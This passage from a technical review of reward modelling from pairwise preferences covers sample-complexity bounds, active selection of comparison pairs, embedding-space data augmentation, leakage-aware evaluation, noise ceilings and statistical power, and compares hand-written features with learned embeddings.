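Here d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and s is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. The number a is larger when very lopsided pairs are rarer. The table uses s = 2 and a = 1, so m = 4.

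| Length of embedding | Exponent m/(m + d) | Growth in n needed to halve the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3-fold |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11-fold |
| 100 | 0.038 | 67-million-fold |
| 2,048 | 0.0019 | about 10^154-fold |

At 2,048 dimensions, the bound is not useful for planning how many comparisons to collect. Over the range of training sizes that Sun and colleagues tested, the power of n falls by 0.4%, but the log²(n) factor, which the table omits, grows by 55%. The bound therefore rises with more comparisons, whereas the classifiers in those experiments generally improved.

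The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst smooth function, which can behave differently in every region of the embedding space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with d. Actual preferences probably depend on far fewer than d directions. The theorem shows that a neural head will learn the reward with enough comparisons if the reward is a smooth function of the embedding, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many are needed.

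Luo and colleagues prove a similar bound that also accounts for how clear people's preferences are. It limits regret, the true score lost by picking the option the model scores highest instead of the best one. If the fitted scores have a mean squared error of E, regret is at most of order E^(1/3). If people are rarely close to evenly split between the best option and another, the exponent rises to 1/(3 − 2α), where α runs from 0 (no such assumption) to 1 (always a clear winner). For E = 0.001, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0, about 0.03 at α = 0.5, and approaches 0.001 as α nears 1.

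Clear gaps can help ranking even though lopsided pairs have low Fisher information, because they make the ranking more tolerant of errors in the scores, while Fisher information measures how fast comparisons reduce those errors. Clear gaps help little with long embeddings, though, since they can at most triple the exponent on n, and at d = 2,048 the tripled exponent is still close to zero.

### Choosing which pairs to label

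If the builder can decide which pairs people compare, the Fisher information can guide the choice. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) trained a small network on frozen embeddings and used the outputs of its last hidden layer as features, because the score is linear in them. Each round, it looked for the batch of pairs whose information matrix had the largest determinant, using the current model's predictions for p. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Another version also counted the information from earlier rounds.

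One study compared eight selection methods on answers from three language models, with a golden reward model as the simulated annotator. In each round, the method selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, drawn from 500 prompts. For the same number of labels, the two D-optimal versions ranked test answers more accurately and varied less between runs than the alternatives, which included picking the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% and picking those with the most lopsided predictions. The D-optimal versions did better with small batches and frequent retraining, which takes little compute on stored embeddings. Human annotators may get bored or careless with difficult pairs, unlike the simulated one, so they could see smaller savings in labels.

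Other results are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing pairs by uncertainty and reward margin had little advantage over choosing them at random, at equal labelling budgets. The language models were trained directly on comparisons of their own new answers, which may already be varied and relevant enough that selection adds little. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested a newer selection method by having the fitted reward models pick one of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The new method beat D-optimal design by less than it beat selective sampling, so D-optimal design is a reasonable baseline for new methods.

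Bergström and colleagues tested their selection rule on human choices. It picks the pair whose predicted probability is most uncertain given what the model has learned so far. On three datasets, it did as well as or better than every alternative. But when people judged how distorted an image was, the choice of rule made only a modest difference. All the rules had to pick from pairs that people had already compared, which made their selections more similar and may have hidden larger differences.

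Random selection is therefore a necessary control. Test comparisons should be random in any case, because pairs chosen to be informative don't represent the pairs the model will be given later.

### Making extra pairs in embedding space

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that produces additional training pairs without writing any new text. LENS first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding to a few numbers (16 in the paper's experiments) and reconstructs the embedding from them. An extra training term pushes chosen and rejected answers apart in the compressed space. LENS then adds random noise to the compressed versions of real answers and decodes the results into new embeddings. Each new embedding keeps the chosen or rejected label of the answer it came from.

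Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 real pairs and expanded them up to eightfold. The baselines used a language model to write new answers and an existing reward model to label them. To test each fitted model, they had it pick the best of 16 answers and scored its picks with a separate "gold" reward model.

| Method | Dialogue, 1,000 pairs | Dialogue, 8× | Summaries, 1,000 pairs | Summaries, 8× |
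| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LENS, small head on embeddings | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, small head on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| New text, fully fine-tuned model | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

LENS took 0.4 hours in total, compared with 5.2 hours for the text-based method. With 100 real pairs, expanding the dataset fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

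The synthetic pairs contain no new human judgments, so the improvement must come from the assumption that small moves in the compressed space don't change which answer is better. Tao and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when the noise and the reconstruction error are small compared with the original gap, but close pairs could still get the wrong label. In practice, using a tenth of the best noise variance lowered the score to 1.63, and using a hundred times the best variance lowered it to 1.51.

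LENS probably works like a penalty. It trains the head to ignore variation that the autoencoder treats as unimportant, whereas noise added directly to the embedding goes in every direction and helps very little. The main comparison doesn't include a linear head with a tuned penalty, which would show how much of the gain simple regularisation could achieve.

### Adding a separate term for each option

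When the same options appear in many comparisons, the builder can combine shared weights with a free term ζ (zeta) for each option:

r(A) = β·x(A) + ζ(A).

The features give a reasonable score early on, and ζ(A) gradually corrects for what they leave out about A. A penalty on the ζ's keeps them near zero until the data support a correction.

Bergström and colleagues call this a hybrid model. On the adverts and faces, it improved as fast as the features-only model at first, then kept improving past that model's plateau. It is also useful as a diagnostic, because if adding the ζ's clearly improves held-out accuracy, the features are missing something.

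They also tested what happens when new options arrive. After 10,000 comparisons among 3,000 faces, they added 3,072 faces that nobody had compared. The features-only model's error barely rose, while the error of TrueSkill, a rating system with only a score per item, rose sharply. The hybrid's error rose by an intermediate amount because it could score the new faces from their features but had not yet learned their ζ's.

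The extra terms help only with options that appear repeatedly. In the full face dataset, each image appears in about 36 comparisons on average. A chatbot answer typically appears in one, so its ζ would mostly reflect that comparison's outcome.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) tested the same combination in simulations with 25 options and 500 comparisons. The combination estimated the true scores better than the features or the separate terms did alone. The simulation favoured it because the true scores were a sum of both parts. Each comparison was also a graded judgment between −1 and 1, which carries more information than a plain choice.

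Fageot and colleagues mainly study a different problem, in which choosing an option can lower its score. Suppose A has features (1, 0), B has (2, 0), and a person chooses A. The difference vector is (−1, 0), so the update reduces the first weight. This correctly lowers B's score by twice as much as A's, but A may drop below a third option with features (0, 1) that wasn't part of the comparison. Adding a separate term ζ for each option counteracts this because the same update raises ζ(A). Fageot and colleagues prove that the chosen option's score never falls if each option has its own term and the features are simple categories, such as the channel that published a video.

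## Comparing two representations fairly

Suppose a team fits one reward model on three hand-written features and another on a 2,048-number embedding. The first predicts 70% of held-out choices correctly and the second 72%. The embedding may be better, but the gap could also come from a better-tuned penalty, from answers that appeared in both the training and test data, or from chance. The following protocol changes only the feature vectors.

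1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use (comparisons, options, prompts or people) and hold out whole groups of that kind.
2. Collect several independent labels for at least a few hundred of the test pairs.
3. Choose the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter, and set aside enough test pairs to detect it.
4. Draw training sets of increasing size, such as 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 comparisons, and give both representations the same draws. Repeat with at least five random seeds.
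5. Use the same family of heads and the same number of tuning trials for both. Make every choice, including the layer and the list of features, on validation comparisons taken from the training data.
6. Run the final models on the test pairs once, and save every predicted probability.
7. Report accuracy, log loss, AUC and calibration at every training size, with error bars for the difference between the two models.

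### Four measures of the same predictions

Held-out accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the chosen option the higher score, with ties counted as half. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives options an 80% chance of being chosen, people choose them about 80% of the time.

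For pairwise data, AUC, the area under the ROC curve, depends on the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one, which is positive when the model is right. If the team enters each comparison in both orders, AUC is the chance that the differences from two randomly drawn comparisons add up to more than zero. A model therefore gets a higher AUC when its score gaps are smaller where it is wrong than where it is right.

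These measures can favour different feature spaces. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 comparisons. Model X always assigns a 95% probability to the option it predicts, and it is right 72 times. Model Y assigns 90% to its prediction on 40 pairs, where it is right 36 times, and 57% on the other 60, where it is right 34 times.

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
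| X | 72% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Y | 70% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

X has the higher accuracy but a worse log loss than guessing, because it is badly overconfident. Shrinking its scores until it gives its preferred option a 72% probability in every pair would cut its log loss to 0.59 without changing its accuracy or AUC. It makes sense to fit one such scaling factor per model on the validation data, so that log loss doesn't mainly reflect the choice of penalty. Y would still have the lower log loss after scaling, because its features separate easy pairs from hard ones.

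*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two chatbot answers, one of them written with access to stored details about that person. Features of the answers' quality and format predicted 67.0% of choices, and features of how the answers used the stored details predicted 62.5%. On the quarter of comparisons where each model was most confident, the figures were 83.1% and 64.2%. The quality and format features were therefore much better at identifying the predictable pairs.

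Accuracy is the natural main measure when a reward model is used to pick the better of two candidates. If training will use the size of the scores, as RLHF does, calibration matters too, and a model can become poorly calibrated while still ordering every pair correctly. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out scores for generated images, using a Bradley–Terry probability as the training reward. A wider gap between the two scores always earned more reward, so the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, even for pairs already in the right order.

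### What each split tests

| Held out | What can still appear in both sets | What the result applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | Options, prompts, people | Missing comparisons in a fixed collection |
| Options | Prompts, people | New answers to known prompts |
| Prompts, with all their answers | People | New requests to a chatbot |
| People, with all their comparisons | Options, prompts | Users who gave no training data |

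Researchers who predict which proteins interact divide test pairs more finely. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows Park and Marcotte's scheme and reports separate results for test pairs with two, one or no proteins in the training data. The same breakdown would suit a collection of paintings that gains new works over time.

Splitting comparisons at random puts many of the same options in both the training and test sets, so a model can predict well just by remembering past winners. Suppose options have a fixed order of quality, people always choose the better one, and options are paired at random. If A beat B in training, A has a 2/3 chance of beating a third option, D, in the test. (A is the best of the three in 1/3 of all orderings and beats B in 1/2 of all orderings, and 1/3 divided by 1/2 is 2/3.) If D also lost to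 a fourth option in training, the chance rises to 5/6. A model could therefore reach 67% to 83% accuracy without learning anything that applies to options absent from training.

This leak can favour the richer representation. An embedding of 2,048 numbers nearly identifies an answer, so the head can learn that this particular answer wins. Many answers share the same counts of words, headings and list items, so a head trained on these counts can memorise much less. A random split can therefore put the embedding ahead even if it is no better on new answers.

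Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, tested methods for predicting which drugs act on which proteins. On conventional test sets, a baseline that used only how often each drug or protein appeared in positive records did about as well as a leading deep learning method. When they balanced the positive and negative records of every drug and protein, the baseline fell almost to chance and the leading method also dropped sharply. ROC curves, precision–recall curves and rank-based measures did not reveal the problem.

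Leakage can also favour the more flexible model. In *Refnd* (2026), a linear model reached a correlation of 0.60 and a small neural network 0.66 when the researchers split short protein sequences at random. When they kept similar sequences on the same side of the split, both models reached about 0.51. Leakage can still raise scores when the encoder is frozen. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) used frozen features to detect leukaemia in images, and the AUC of two classifiers was 0.039 higher when images from the same patient could fall on both sides of the split. The researchers expect a larger effect in fine-tuned networks but did not test this.

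With chatbot data, overlap between the training and test sets usually comes from shared prompts. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* used, has 10,461 comparisons but only 5,323 distinct prompts. *ResponseRank* drew 2,000 test comparisons at random from the 9,846 that were short enough. If every prompt had two comparisons, about 80% of the test comparisons would have a prompt that also occurs in the full training set. Such a test doesn't measure performance on new prompts. A team that wants to measure this should put all comparisons for a prompt and its close paraphrases in the same set, either training or test.

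The effect of overlap between training and test data is hard to predict. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that some of its training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. After the developers removed the overlap and retrained, the scores went up.

A pretrained encoder may also have been trained on the test material. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI-written research hypotheses based on the scientists' own preprints. They left out arXiv partly because language models are routinely trained on its papers. Hand-written features don't carry this risk, so comparing them with an embedding should ideally involve test material newer than the encoder.

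### The noise ceiling

People's choices are partly inconsistent, which limits the accuracy of any model. Suppose people split 80/20 on every pair. The best possible model always predicts the more popular option and is right 80% of the time, which is the noise ceiling. Two people agree 68% of the time, because both choose the popular option 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the other 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A model with 72% accuracy would exceed the rate of human agreement but still be 8 points below the noise ceiling.

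The agreement rate alone does not determine the ceiling on a model's accuracy. If people agree at a rate A and every pair is equally lopsided, the ceiling is (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, or 80% for A = 68%. If instead 36% of pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, people would also agree 68% of the time, but the ceiling would be 68%. Other mixtures with the same agreement rate give ceilings between these two. Collecting more than two labels per pair narrows the range by showing how disagreement is spread across pairs.

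In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare pairs of graphic designs, with five labels per pair. The images came from four text-to-image models released between December 2025 and February 2026. The designers judged 4,320 pairs in all, on nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The votes were 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%, so two designers judging the same pair agreed only about 58% of the time.

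Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer agrees with the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. However, their formula is the majority's share of all five votes, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority. Removing that vote and giving half credit for 2–2 ties lowers the figure to 60%. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses both kinds of calculation, as upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. Including a person's own judgments makes the estimate too high, while leaving them out makes it too low because an average over a few other people is noisy. The ceiling for predicting one designer's choices is therefore probably between 60% and 74%. The vote counts are close to what five people would produce if every pair split about 70/30, which would put the ceiling near 70%.

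Predicting the panel's majority is easier than predicting an individual's choice, because voting averages out some of the noise. If people split 70/30 on every pair, a model that always picked the more popular design would match a five-person majority about 84% of the time. Zhu and colleagues may therefore be too strict in suspecting leakage in any result above 78%. The accuracy ceilings for individual choices and majority votes are not interchangeable.

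The instructions to annotators also matter. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could declare a tie. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of the disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other chose an answer. Dropping ties from a dataset would therefore raise both measured agreement and reported accuracy. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators followed a scoring guide for legal answers and agreed about 80% of the time in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs.

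Asking the same person again measures how consistent that person's choices are, which is the relevant limit for a model that knows who is choosing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68% of them. On pairs where they had first called one answer "much better", they made the same choice 73.9% of the time. The researchers describe their model's 72.8% accuracy on such pairs as approaching this consistency, but the accuracy ceiling could be as high as 85% if people favor one answer equally strongly in every pair. The 73.9% figure is also rough, since it comes from only 46 comparisons.

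Agreement measured on another task is even weaker evidence. Bao and colleagues' reward models predicted 62% to 69% of scientists' preferences between hypotheses, which the paper compares with 61% agreement between reviewers of conference papers. Even if the reviewers and scientists had judged the same things, 61% agreement would be compatible with an accuracy ceiling of up to 73%.

The team should also use separate labels to estimate the ceiling and to score the model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups. A model that clearly beats the ceiling is then a reason to check for leaked labels, an underestimated ceiling or a mismatch between the ceiling and scoring procedures.

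### Giving both representations the same chance

The choice of head can matter as much as the representation. Zhu and colleagues tried several sizes and regularisation settings for a head that scores each image separately on frozen embeddings, and accuracy stayed at about 58.3%, give or take 1.1 points. A head that took both images as input together reached 61.1%. A team that used the first head with one encoder and the second with another could mistakenly attribute that 2.8-point difference to the encoder.

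Even when both representations use the same family of heads, each needs its own search for settings at each training size, because a penalty that suits 3 features is unlikely to suit 2,048. A fair rule is to allow both the same number of trials. Fine-tuning adds more settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so the team should report how many settings it tried.

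Choosing an encoder layer by its test accuracy inflates that accuracy. Suppose an encoder has 24 equally good layers, and any two of the resulting reward models disagree on 10% of 1,000 test pairs. The layer with the highest test accuracy would beat the average by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, if the layers' chance errors are otherwise independent. Hand-written features have the same problem if someone thinks of them while reading test comparisons.

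*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a protocol close to the one here. The researchers divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's choices with a model fitted on the other four. A language model proposed the features from the training participants' choices alone, and the researchers standardised the features and chose the penalty within the training data. They repeated this for ten random divisions and averaged the ten predictions for each comparison before calculating accuracy. This may give their model a slight advantage, because an average of several models often beats a single one. For the competing methods, they reported the best of several prompts or formats, which favours those methods.

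**Seeds.** A penalised linear head has only one best set of weights for a given training set, so a new seed changes the result only if it draws different training comparisons. Even many seeds show only part of the uncertainty, because the test pairs stay the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions correctly. If both are deterministic, rerunning them never changes the result, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. The error bars should therefore reflect the sampling of both training comparisons and test pairs.

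**Learning curves.** If hand-written features reach 66% accuracy with 500 comparisons and then stop improving, while an embedding reaches 61% with 500, 66% with 2,000 and 71% with 16,000, then which one is more accurate depends on how many comparisons are used. Full learning curves show the difference in accuracy at each number of comparisons and how many more comparisons the embedding needs to reach 66%. Sun and colleagues found that the ranking of frozen and fine-tuned models can also depend on the amount of label noise, so a result from clean labels may not hold for noisy ones.

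**Presentation order.** A reward model that scores options separately gives the same result in either order, but a language model that reads both options together may not. Zhu and colleagues showed six such language models each pair of designs in both orders. Depending on the model, it chose the same position both times for 44% to 87% of pairs. They counted these pairs as ties with half credit, so a model with 87% ties could score at most 56.5%. The effect was small in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where a judge's accuracy was 58.1% with one order and 57.9% with both.

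Presenting candidates in a fixed order can also inflate results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a scorer that received candidates in random order during training but always received the preferred one first in testing. It had become biased toward the first position, which made it look accurate. Scoring both orders removed the error.

### How many test pairs are enough

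When two models score the same pairs, only the pairs that exactly one model gets right provide information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. If these pairs are a share q of the n test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/n).

Suppose two models score 72% and 70% on the same test pairs, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of those pairs (q = 10%). The 2-point difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, with about 960 pairs. Exactly one model would be right on 96 of these, the better model on about 58 and the other on about 38. If each model had its own test pairs, the variances of the two accuracies would add, and each model would need about 4,000 pairs.

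With 960 shared pairs, however, a true difference of 2 points would produce a significant result only about half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Connor's 1987 formula, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses to compare two versions of a deployed model, gives a requirement of about 1,950 pairs. The table lists the shared test pairs needed for 80% power in other cases.

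| Pairs on which exactly one model is right | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 930 |

Very different representations probably belong in the lower rows. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 72% made independent errors, exactly one would be right on 41% of pairs, and testing both on the same pairs would save nothing. Similar models make many of the same errors. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that testing both models on the same items reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). A pilot test with a few hundred pairs gives a usable estimate of q.

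Small test sets often can't support the rankings that people draw from them. *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 test items in its main set, and its five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on only 3.6% of them on average. By the benchmark's own calculation, which uses a stricter 1% significance level, it can reliably detect differences of 3.6 points or more between such systems, but the largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

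All these numbers assume independent test pairs. Several comparisons by the same person, or about the same prompt, contain less information than the same number from different people and prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors that account for this grouping and for scoring both representations on the same pairs. A simple alternative is the bootstrap, which draws whole prompts or people at random with replacement and recalculates the difference in accuracy, a few thousand times over. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject in one benchmark, the data could not separate six of nine neighbouring ranks, up from four.

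The calculation also treats the two fitted models as fixed. It can show that one model beats another, but a claim about representations should hold across different training draws. If the embedding scores 2 points higher on average but lower with two of the five seeds, a larger test set will not resolve whether it is the better representation.

### Simulated annotators

A full learning curve with repeated labels and thousands of test pairs is expensive with human annotators but cheap with simulated ones. Researchers can also set a simulated annotator's error rate exactly and test against its noise-free preferences, which removes the limit that label noise puts on measured accuracy. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues used a golden reward model to score one million test answers, 500 for each of 2,000 prompts, which would hardly be feasible with people.

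The simulated noise is simpler than human noise, however. Sun and colleagues made errors depend only on the gap between the two golden scores, but people also get tired, favour the response shown in a certain position, or reward length when they haven't checked the facts. A representation that records length very clearly might do well with human labels partly because of such habits, an advantage it would not have in the simulation.

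A more serious concern for comparing representations is that the golden reward model acting as annotator has its own representation. It is usually a language model with a head on top, so its preferences depend on what that language model encodes about an answer. An encoder from the same family, or one trained on similar data, may encode the same information in a similar form. It would then need fewer comparisons to reproduce the golden scores, without being any better at predicting people's choices.

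*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives indirect evidence for this kind of favouritism. It tested language models as judges of other models, some of which had trained on text the judge had written. In most pairings, the judges favoured the models related to them. The experiment concerned the answers being compared, not the encoder that describes them, so it doesn't show how large the effect on a representation would be.

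A crossed design can measure how much an encoder benefits when the golden reward model that labels the data comes from the same model family. The team takes one encoder and one golden reward model from each of two families and runs all four combinations. If each encoder does best with the annotator from its own family, the simulation is mostly measuring the similarity between encoder and annotator. If one encoder does best with both annotators, the result is more credible, although the annotators may still share errors that people wouldn't make. The team can then use its human labels at one or two points on the learning curve to check whether the same encoder does best there.

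## Using hand-written features

A designer who writes features by hand decides in advance which differences between options can affect the score. The list is usually short, so the head has few weights to learn, and people can read the fitted weights to see what the model rewards. However, leaving out features that influence people's choices causes approximation error.

### Choosing the features

Designers can start by asking people who know the task which features matter. For *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) consulted engineers about simulated jet flying and defined 30 features, such as distance to another jet, altitude, roll and g-force. The same list had to work for three tasks: following a jet, chasing one and approaching a runway. They wanted it to cover what mattered in all three without making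 the right reward for any of them too obvious. Their reward model was a tree of simple rules about these features, so a reader could trace how it scored each moment of a flight.

Simulated annotators made the choices in this study, and their scoring formulas used only features from the same list (three of the 30 for the simplest task). The list therefore contained every relevant feature, so the experiments tested whether the reward model could pick out the right ones, but not whether the engineers had thought of them all.

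The designer also has to choose each feature's form, because a linear head can only multiply the feature by a constant. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) described simulated driving by four features: keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding another car. Speed enters as −(v − 1)², where 1 is the desired speed, so driving too slowly or too fast lowers the score. The collision feature covers an ellipse instead of a circle because cars are longer than they are wide. They designed all four features so that higher values meant better driving. This let them rule out negative weights before seeing any data, which left less to learn from the comparisons.

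### When the learning curve stops rising

The usual sign of an omitted feature is a learning curve that levels off below the noise ceiling. Suppose people always pick the option with the higher true score, so the ceiling is 100%. Suppose each score difference is the sum of two independent, bell-shaped parts, one that the features capture and one that they miss. If the missing part accounts for 10% of the variance, the best possible model using these features gets 90% of choices right. At 20% it gets 85% right, and at 50% it gets 75% right.

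Hand-written features often correlate with qualities the designer omitted. For example, word count can partly stand in for thoroughness, which raises accuracy but makes the omission harder to notice.

A plateau can also mean that the features contain the right information in a form the linear head can't use well. Fitting boosted trees to the same features is a quick way to check. If the trees clearly beat the linear head, the form was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the designer can look for what validation pairs have in common where several people agreed but the model was wrong.

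### Adding a learned feature to four driving features

Katz and colleagues tried to fill such gaps automatically. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare pairs of simulated trajectories for a car as a neighbouring car changes lanes. Each driver judged 100 pairs, 70 for training and 30 for validation, and then 75 test pairs that were the same for everyone. One reward model used only the four hand-coded features. The other added a fifth, computed by a small neural network trained on that driver's choices. The researchers trained the network 40 times per driver and averaged the test accuracy of the five versions that did best in validation.

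The fifth feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except one. That driver, user 3, had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features, and Katz and colleagues suggest that the four features already described this driver's preferences well. Other drivers with high initial accuracy also gained little. Luck may have contributed to user 3's result, since an accuracy of 85% on 75 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points, and the highest of 15 such figures is probably a little too high. The smallest gains amount to only one or two test pairs, but if the fifth feature made no difference, 14 or more of the 15 drivers would improve only about once in 2,000 times.

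The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The hand-coded features use almost the same information, so most of the gain probably came from computing a better function of it. For user 1, the learned feature had a sharp peak when the car pointed straight down the road. The hand-coded heading feature is the sine of the angle, which barely changes near that point, so it can't represent a strong dislike of small swerves.

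The study may understate how much the four features miss. The researchers generated the trajectories by optimising weighted sums of those same features, so the pairs were not designed to differ in anything else.

### Raw payoffs and psychological features

A researcher can write down every payoff and probability that a participant saw in a gamble, so the raw description needn't omit anything. Hand-written features can then help only by putting the same information in a better form. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) describes each choice between two gambles with 12 numbers, which cover the gambles and the stage of the experiment. Its models predict the share of people who will choose the first gamble.

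The hand-written features come from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological theory. In this theory, people compare expected payoffs, but they also tend to assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, respond to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoid the gamble they are more likely to regret immediately. The table shows the mean squared errors that Bourgin and colleagues report on data from a 2015 competition with 90 training problems.

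| Learning method | Raw description | Features from BEAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.0739 | 0.0181 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0715 | 0.0162 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0552 | 0.0101 |
| Random forest | 0.0613 | 0.0087 |

For the random forest, which averages many decision trees, the typical error fell from about 25 percentage points to 9. BEAST alone had a mean squared error of 0.0099, which is a typical error of about 10 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the theory.

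Some of these features, such as the chance of regretting a choice, describe the pair and so don't give either gamble its own score.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a later competition with 210 training problems and 60 test problems. The winning entry used boosted trees, with BEAST's features and predictions among the inputs. The only one of the 20 entries without any behavioural theory came 16th. Its predictions were about as good as the average choice of 15 other people, while the winner's were about as good as the average choice of 24. The second-placed entry used no machine learning and was not significantly worse than the winner. A review, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), cites a follow-up competition with 210 training pairs in which "relatively generic machine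 learning models" outperformed psychological theories. The winner's algorithm was generic, but its inputs included the features and predictions of a behavioural theory.

The choice of theory greatly affects accuracy. Plonsky and colleagues gave a random forest the raw description plus the prediction of one theory at a time, then tested it on 48 problems without feedback or hidden probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.0092 with BEAST and 0.0190 with a version of cumulative prospect theory, the best-known account of how people distort payoffs and probabilities. It was 0.0375 with the priority heuristic, a simple rule of thumb. Every theory's prediction worked better as an input to the forest than by itself.

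More data can replace much of this knowledge. Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. They compared two neural networks that received the raw description. One started from random weights, and the other was first trained to imitate BEAST on about 100,000 artificial problems. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the errors were 0.039 with random starting weights and 0.016 with BEAST pretraining. With all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.00947 and 0.00945.

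Later work found that the theory can help even when data are plentiful, contrary to what that result suggests. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the competition paper, reports that boosted trees with BEAST's features predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. This held on two large datasets, and the model also transferred well to new experimental settings. The results may differ because further training can overwrite what a network learned from BEAST, whereas features remain available however much data there is. The learning algorithms also differed, so the features may not be the only cause.

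### Knowing the right features is not always enough

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) showed 82 people two photographs in each of 60 trials. Participants picked one, then saw the reward for both. The researchers chose the single feature that determined each participant's rewards, which was how metallic, food-related or animal-related the image was. No photograph appeared twice, so participants had to generalise from earlier images.

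The properties used to generate the task came from 49 readable features that other researchers had derived from people's similarity judgments. Demircan and colleagues compared these properties with embeddings from 86 pretrained networks. For each representation, they trained a linear model on the images and rewards a participant had seen so far and used it to estimate the rewards of the next two images. They then used the difference between these estimates to predict the participant's choice.

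Their measure was McFadden's R², which is one minus the model's log loss divided by the log loss of random guessing. They calculated it by cross-validation, leaving out one trial at a time. Random guessing scores zero, and an R² of 0.1 would mean a log loss of 0.62 instead of 0.69. Seven of the 86 embeddings predicted choices better than the features that had generated the rewards. Six of those seven came from CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with their captions.

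Participants did not know the rule and presumably based their guesses on their own sense of which images were alike. CLIP may capture that sense better than the 49 features do. Demircan and colleagues show examples in which CLIP and the participants made the same mistake. However, the participants were learning rewards that the experimenters had set, not stating their tastes, so the result doesn't show that CLIP would predict which photographs people like.

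Some evidence about tastes comes from paintings. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) predicted the average ratings that five people gave to 477 abstract and representational paintings. It compared models using 11 hand-crafted features, such as brightness, symmetry and edge density, with models using 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise objects. Each model trained on only about 140 paintings. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that each model explained.

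| Rating | 11 hand-crafted features | ResNet-50 embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty, abstract | 0.090 | 0.385 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| Beauty, representational | 0.283 | 0.344 |
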